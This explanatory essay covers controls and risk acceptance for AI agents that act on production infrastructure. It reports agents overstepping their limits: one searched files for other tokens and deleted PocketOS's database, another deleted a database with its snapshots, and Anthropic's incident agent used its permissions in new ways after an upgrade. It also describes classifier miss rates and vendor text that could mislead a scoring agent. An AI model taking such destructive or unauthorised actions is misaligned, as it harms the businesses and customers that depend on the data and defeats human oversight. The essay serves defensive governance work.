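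The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. If it received those too, the agent's explanations might lead it to classify a harmful deletion as safe, or hostile text in a file might mislead both models. Without them, though, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as which job to cancel.

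When the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

The outage agent has no user request for a classifier to judge its actions against. When Anthropic showed its classifier only the tool calls, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A company using a similar check for an outage agent would have to replace the user's messages with a written job description and the details of the open incident. None of Anthropic's published tests measures how well that would work.

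In one of Anthropic's examples of behaviour that auto mode is meant to block, an agent gets an authentication error and begins searching files for other tokens. The PocketOS incident began in much the same way. Crane's agent ran in Cursor, so it didn't have this check. Auto mode's classifier might have stopped the agent, but its miss rate of nearly 17 per cent is too high to rely on when an agent has a token that can delete everything.

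Anthropic has since improved the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after the changes. The 17 per cent miss rate came from a different test, on 52 real actions, so these figures don't show that it has fallen.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though people caught so little in the experiment. The advice makes sense if the reviewer sees few requests, knows the system and has time to check the target. A reviewer who just clicks through prompts could do worse than the automatic review.

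### Making a write reversible

Staff can often limit the damage from a bad approval if the agent's write doesn't take full effect at once. A draft email does nothing until a person sends it. A pull request leaves production unchanged until someone merges it, although the November code fix depended on a careful reviewer. Railway lets users collect infrastructure changes and review the diff before applying any of them.

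With delayed deletion, the resource disappears from use immediately, but the provider keeps the data for a fixed time, and the company must notice the deletion within that time. Railway's 48 hours would have been ample for PocketOS, whose customers needed the data the next morning. But if nobody opens a database at weekends, a deletion at 4 p.m. on Friday would become permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. The delay should be longer than the longest time a loss could go unnoticed.

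The agent also mustn't be able to end the delay early. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a deleted volume still counts towards his storage limit, which prevents him from deploying a replacement, and asks for a way to force the deletion. That request is reasonable from a person, but if the agent's token could also force deletion, one extra call would remove the protection.

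Backups need the same separation. A backup is no help if it disappears with the original or if the agent's credentials can delete it. Madden mentions another agent that deleted a database along with its snapshots. A company also needs to know how old its latest backup is. Restoring the latest hourly backup loses at most an hour of orders, but the backup PocketOS first restored was missing three months of bookings.

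For ordinary files, an administrator can permit writing without permitting deletion. Claude Cowork offers this as one of three settings for a folder, between read-only and full access. This setting protects against deletion, but an agent that can edit a file may still be able to erase its contents, so the company also needs to keep earlier versions.

Changes to a database's structure are harder to undo because deleting a column may destroy data that no reverse command can recreate. Prisma 8 labels each step in a planned change, so a company can let an agent add columns by itself but require approval for any step marked destructive. Prisma has also announced a service that will try a change on a copy of the database, then back up the original before changing it. The agent would ask the service to make the change and would never hold the database's credentials, which would close the gap Madden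 concedes.

### What an undo can't restore

A deletion is only partly reversible when a business needs the data before it can be restored. PocketOS got its data back after two days, but that didn't help the rental firms whose customers had already arrived on Saturday.

Disclosure can't be undone, even by deleting the message. The shop can replace an exposed password, but someone may already have used it. External emails and many payments can't be fully undone either. A correction or refund may reduce the harm, but it depends on another person or company.

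Bad advice can also have irreversible effects. If someone restarts the database on the agent's mistaken recommendation, deleting the recommendation won't recover the orders that failed during the restart.

### What current products ask about

Commercial agents differ in which actions need a person's approval. Of these agents, Railway Agent is the most similar to the shop's outage agent because it manages services and diagnoses failed deployments. Kiro and Claude Code are mainly for programming.

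| Product and mode | What it can do without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Railway Agent | Diagnose faults, propose code fixes | Destructive changes wait for a user's review |
| Kiro, by default | Nothing | It asks before each action |
| Claude Code with prompts | Read files | It asks before writing, running commands or using the network |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Read, edit project files, take actions the classifier allows | The classifier blocks them; Claude Code asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
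| Claude Code in auto mode, unattended | The same | The process ends at the same limits |

The unattended mode is the most relevant to a service account because nobody is there to answer. Ending the process could leave a repair half finished, as could an automatic stop triggered by an alert.

Railway's approach focuses people's attention on the actions where mistakes do the most harm, but Abdelwahab doesn't define "destructive". Restarting a healthy database can take down a shop even though it deletes no data. He also claims that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent using Railway's newer connection to "go rogue". This is too strong, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

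A company therefore has to classify the writes itself. The table classifies the online shop's writes by how easily staff could reverse each one and how far its effects could spread. For writes that need an automatic check, a policy service like the one described earlier could make the decision.

| Write | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a postmortem | Yes | People who open the draft | None, if the agent can write only in one folder |
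| Post in a locked incident channel | The message, but not what people have read | Members of the channel, including other agents | Automatic limits on channel and rate |
| Propose a code change | Yes, until someone merges it | Test systems at first, then production | Isolated tests, then a careful reviewer |
| Restart one checkout server | No, but the interruption is short | Some checkout customers | Automatic check of the incident and target |
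| Change a server setting | Yes, if the record includes the old value | Everything on that server | Automatic check of the permitted range |
| Restart the customer database | No, and failed orders may be lost | The whole shop | The engineer's approval, after she checks the diagnosis |
| Remove a database column | Only from a backup | Every service that uses the data | Trial on a copy, fresh backup, a person's approval |
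| Delete a volume with a delay | Yes, until the delay ends | Everything that uses the volume | A person's approval, with the volume's name and backup date |
| Delete a volume or backup permanently | No | Possibly the whole company | Keep this permission from the agent |
| Send customer data outside the company | No | Anyone who receives a copy | Block it; a person sends anything necessary |

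## Who accepts the remaining risk, and when the acceptance should lapse

Suppose the online shop lets its outage agent do only the two mildest things on that list: draft postmortems and post in a locked incident channel. At 2:30 a.m. the agent could still post a wrong diagnosis that a tired engineer believes. No permission setting removes that risk, so somebody has to decide whether the shop will accept it. Clinton doesn't name the person who decided this for Anthropic's incident agent, or say what would have changed that person's mind.

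### A person who can refuse

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), written mainly for US federal agencies, has an authorising official decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Other staff may gather evidence and advise, but the official can't delegate the acceptance. Before deciding, she reads the assessment reports and the plans for fixing known weaknesses. She also consults the executive responsible for risk across the organisation, because one system's risk can depend on another's.

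The official then authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation includes conditions, an end date or a schedule of reviews, and any events that should trigger an earlier review. The system's owner must acknowledge and carry out the conditions. The official checks that the owner does so, and can withdraw the authorisation if, for example, the monitoring lapses.

The division between owner and official suits agents well. The engineer who built the outage agent wants to stop doing a tedious job at night, so someone with less to gain should decide whether it runs. In a small company, the same person may both want the agent and approve it. A written record then at least lets an outsider check the reasoning.

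NIST leaves the organisation to decide how much residual risk it will tolerate, how often to review a system, and how formal the process should be.

### Setting the criteria first

If a company decides what risk is tolerable only after it has assessed an agent, the agent's supporters can adjust the standard to fit the result. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the government body that develops Singapore's digital industries, gives guidance on setting criteria for agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places it among the country's non-binding frameworks. The IMDA framework lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be, such as access to sensitive data and whether staff can reverse the agent's actions, and factors that affect how likely a failure is, such as autonomy and task complexity.

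The framework notes briefly that some risk will always remain after a company has applied its controls. It says organisations should determine whether that risk is "of a tolerable level and can be accepted", but sets no threshold.

One of its case studies shows how a company can set its own. Dayos, a business-software company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include production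 deployments and permission changes.

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show that the tiers are in the right places. Still, with the tiers defined in advance, staff already know whether the agent can change a permission.

Clinton suggests that each review look for the conditions under which the company would approve an agent. This is a constructive way to treat a colleague's request, provided the company can still reject an agent that no conditions would make acceptable. He also wants the result to reach people who can act on it. His example is a company with ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, "or something like it", supported by a live risk register and an executive risk council. He says a company that already has ISO 27001, the equivalent for information security, can often add 42001 with its current auditor.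 The company would still have to specify who can decide between council meetings.

### A specimen record

The record below is an illustration with invented figures, not Anthropic's document. It covers an agent at the online shop with permissions like those of Anthropic's incident agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reads production logs, with customer fields masked, while an incident is open. Model version and instructions as of 12 October 2026 |
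| Allowed writes | Open an incident channel, post there at most once every two minutes, and create documents in one folder. No edits, deletions, permission changes or outside connections |
| Who can act on its posts | Engineers in the channel. The coding agent refuses its requests |
| Worst credible outcome | An engineer follows a wrong diagnosis and restarts the customer database at a busy time. The shop loses about $60,000 in sales, and up to 1,500 customers have failed orders |
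| Detection claim | If the agent posts a customer's address, staff stop it within 25 minutes |
| How staff tested it | On three nights, the agent's account posted a fake address without warning the engineer. Staff stopped it after 16, 19 and 23 minutes |
| What no alert covers | Wrong diagnoses. An engineer reads the full record of one incident in ten |
| Accepted risks | Someone in the channel sees a mildly sensitive log line. A wrong diagnosis prolongs an outage |
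| Risks not accepted | A real customer address in a post. A change to production that no person approved |
| Owner | The head of on-call engineering, by name |
| Accepted by | The chief operating officer, by name, who may accept losses of up to $100,000 per incident |
| Expiry | 12 January 2027, or earlier if a listed change occurs. Without renewal, the account's access ends automatically |

Three successful trials are weak evidence for the detection claim. If staff took longer than 25 minutes on one night in five, all three trials would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. It would take 14 trials to bring the chance of every one succeeding below 5 per cent. The record should therefore give the number of trials as well as the result, so that the person signing can see how weak the evidence is.

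Clinton's published answers about Anthropic's agent include nothing like the row on who can act on the agent's posts. If the reviewers had used that row, they would have had to ask about the coding agent before November 2025.

The chief operating officer's $100,000 limit extends a rule in the Singapore framework that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. By the same logic, a manager who can approve $10,000 of spending shouldn't be able to accept a possible loss of $500,000.

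Software should enforce the expiry, because people ignore calendar reminders. Another of IMDA's case studies describes Terminal 3, a data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director must issue a new credential that specifies which records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. If the director forgets to renew the credential, the agent stops. This description comes from the company itself.

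### Changes that should reopen the decision

An end date alone would let an agent run for months after the facts in its record had changed. IMDA recommends defining events that start a review, such as model updates, changes to tools, unusual behaviour and new regulations. It also recommends matching the depth of the review to the risk of the change.

A new model can use the same permissions differently, as Anthropic's agent did in November 2025. The shop can replay old incidents with the new model in a test channel and look for messages to new recipients or requests the old model never made. If the new behaviour appears in one incident in 20, ten replays have about a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, and 45 replays have about a 90 per cent chance. The old model can keep working during the review, so the engineer still has help while the upgrade is delayed. A company that rents its model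 also needs a contract that provides a fixed version or advance notice of model changes.

New instructions are harder to classify. The Singapore framework gives prompt refinements as an example of a minor change that may need only a light review. That makes sense for correcting a channel's name, but adding a line such as "if nobody has answered, get the problem fixed" could produce the same behaviour as the November upgrade. The shop should classify an edit by what it instructs the agent to do, however short the edit is.

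A new tool plainly changes what the agent is allowed to write, but a new data source can be overlooked because the agent only reads it. A new log field, for example, may contain customers' details or text that an attacker supplied. The shop should check for both before connecting the source.

A new neighbouring agent is the change the owner is most likely to miss. Suppose another team adds an agent that reads incident channels and can restart services, so that the outage agent's messages can now lead to restarts. That team knows about the new agent, so it should be the one to give notice. Its own acceptance record should list the channels the new agent responds to, and it should tell the owners of every agent that posts there before the new agent starts. Otherwise each owner may accept the risk of their own agent without anyone accepting the combined risk.

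A failed detection test should immediately suspend the agent's right to post, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The shop calculated its possible loss on the assumption that a bad post would stay up for at most 25 minutes, and without a working alert it could stay up until morning. The agent could still search logs and show the results to the engineer who asked for them.

The list of reviewable changes has to stay short. If each of the shop's 40 agents had five a month, the chief operating officer would have 200 decisions to make each month and would soon approve them without reading them. The acceptance has an end date to cover changes that nobody reported. NIST lets an organisation drop the date after a complete initial review, once its continuous monitoring is good enough. The shop should keep the date unless its monitoring also covers the agents around this one.

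### Can software keep the register current?

Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed quarterly can't govern systems that change faster than staff can document their risks. A change made at a random time would wait an average of six and a half weeks for a quarterly review, and up to 13 weeks. He recommends automating the register, possibly by connecting an agent to the security review process. The agent would revise the risk scores and send them to the people who can accept the risks, because he wants humans to keep making that decision.

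NIST's 2018 framework makes a similar distinction. It lets automated tools alert the official to an event that needs review, but the official remains accountable for "explicitly understanding and accepting the risk".

The arrangement is weakest when the software doesn't forward a change that matters. Suppose the shop's systems change 200 times in a quarter and 20 of the changes matter. The software forwards 30 changes, including 17 of the 20, and she reads every one carefully. The other three take effect because the software filtered them out, and nobody has accepted them, although the register shows her name. If she also read a random tenth of the 170 changes it held back, she would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three.

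Fixed rules are a better safeguard. The shop can require the software to forward every new model, tool, data source and neighbouring agent to her, whatever its score. The scoring agent would then help her decide what to read first, and could add changes to her list but not remove them.

It also shouldn't be able to lower a score or renew an acceptance by itself, because some of what it reads may come from outsiders. Anthropic's compliance agents read vendors' answers to security questionnaires and notices about vendors' subcontractors. This is untrusted content by Clinton's definition, since a vendor writes it. A vendor with something to hide could add text meant to make the agent score it as safe.

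Even if every important change reaches the official, she may approve changes by habit. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take, since few rejections and quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. The shop could track renewals the same way, but as with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. A better test would be to slip in a record with an obvious fault, such as a failed detection test, and see whether she rejects it. She also has little real authority over the agent if it keeps running while its supporters appeal her refusal, or if it renews itself when she doesn't answer.

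### Reading the incident record at renewal

When the acceptance expires, the shop will want to know whether broad permissions have been causing incidents. Comparing its agents seems an obvious way to find out, but it can easily mislead. Suppose the shop's 40 agents had these incidents in a year:

| Agents | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing infrastructure | 8 of 16 had an incident | 2 of 4 had an incident |
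| Office work | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |
| All agents | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Agents with broad permissions had incidents four times as often as the other agents. But half of the infrastructure agents had an incident, both among those with broad permissions and among those without, and none of the office agents did. The whole difference arose because broad permissions went mainly to agents with riskier jobs.

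Cause and effect may also be reversed. After an incident, staff may inspect an agent more closely and only then discover that it had too much access, or they may give it more access to help with the repair. They may also monitor powerful agents better and so record more of their mistakes.

A survey that compares whole companies can have the same errors, and it provides less information about what each agent does. Careless companies may both grant too much access and have more incidents for other reasons. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. If the question is whether an agent has ever exceeded its intended scope, an unwanted message and a deleted database both count as a yes.

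The shop needs statistics to learn how often narrower permissions prevent harm and how often they stop useful work. It could collect them by narrowing the permissions of a random half of the agents that do the same job, then counting incidents and unfinished tasks in both halves. It can tell without statistics that removing a delete permission prevents direct deletions.

### Losses that fall on other people

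A chief operating officer can accept lost sales on the shop's behalf, but not the risk to customers that strangers may learn where they live. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, car rental firms lost their bookings, and neither they nor the drivers waiting at their counters had agreed to that risk.

If the shop counts only its own losses, it may accept a risk that isn't worth taking overall. Suppose a more powerful agent would save the shop $30,000 a year but have a 2 per cent yearly chance of leaking customer records. A leak would cost the shop $200,000 and its customers $2 million. The shop's expected loss is $4,000 a year, well below the savings. Its customers' expected loss is another $40,000 a year, and the total of $44,000 is more than the agent saves.

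NIST tells the authorising official to consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to her own organisation. It also treats privacy risk as the effect on the people concerned, separate from the effect on the organisation. A senior privacy official takes part in the process, and NIST acknowledges that the two officials may not be able to agree. A company could copy this by having someone whose job is to protect customers co-sign any risk-acceptance record that involves possible losses outside the company.

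The EU's AI Act deals more directly with harm to other people. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, whoever is responsible for a high-risk AI system must manage its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". Testing must use measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. The article doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. It covers only risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce.

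The Commission's original draft was stricter, applying the test to "any" residual risk, where the final text has "the relevant residual risk". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's approach unworkable. It proposed weighing costs against benefits and involving more of the people affected, but Article 9 doesn't explicitly require either. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" using an older safety principle, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". For the outage agent, that would rule out accepting a risk that a simple limit on posting could reduce with almost no effort or expense. This is a scholarly interpretation, and the Act doesn't contain the phrase.

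These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that an amendment moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The summary gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the listed uses. An agent that investigates an online shop's outages doesn't fit any of these examples, but they aren't the full list, so a company whose services people depend on for their safety should check the annex itself.

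For most incident agents, the company has to decide for itself how to treat other people's losses. Asking every customer for consent is impractical, and a line in the terms of service is weak evidence that anyone agreed. It makes more sense to separate the losses the company can repair from those it can't. If a wrong diagnosis prolongs an outage, the company can refund failed orders and include the refunds in its loss estimate. It can't take back a customer's address once someone has read it, so it should mask addresses before the agent sees the logs instead of asking an executive to accept that risk.
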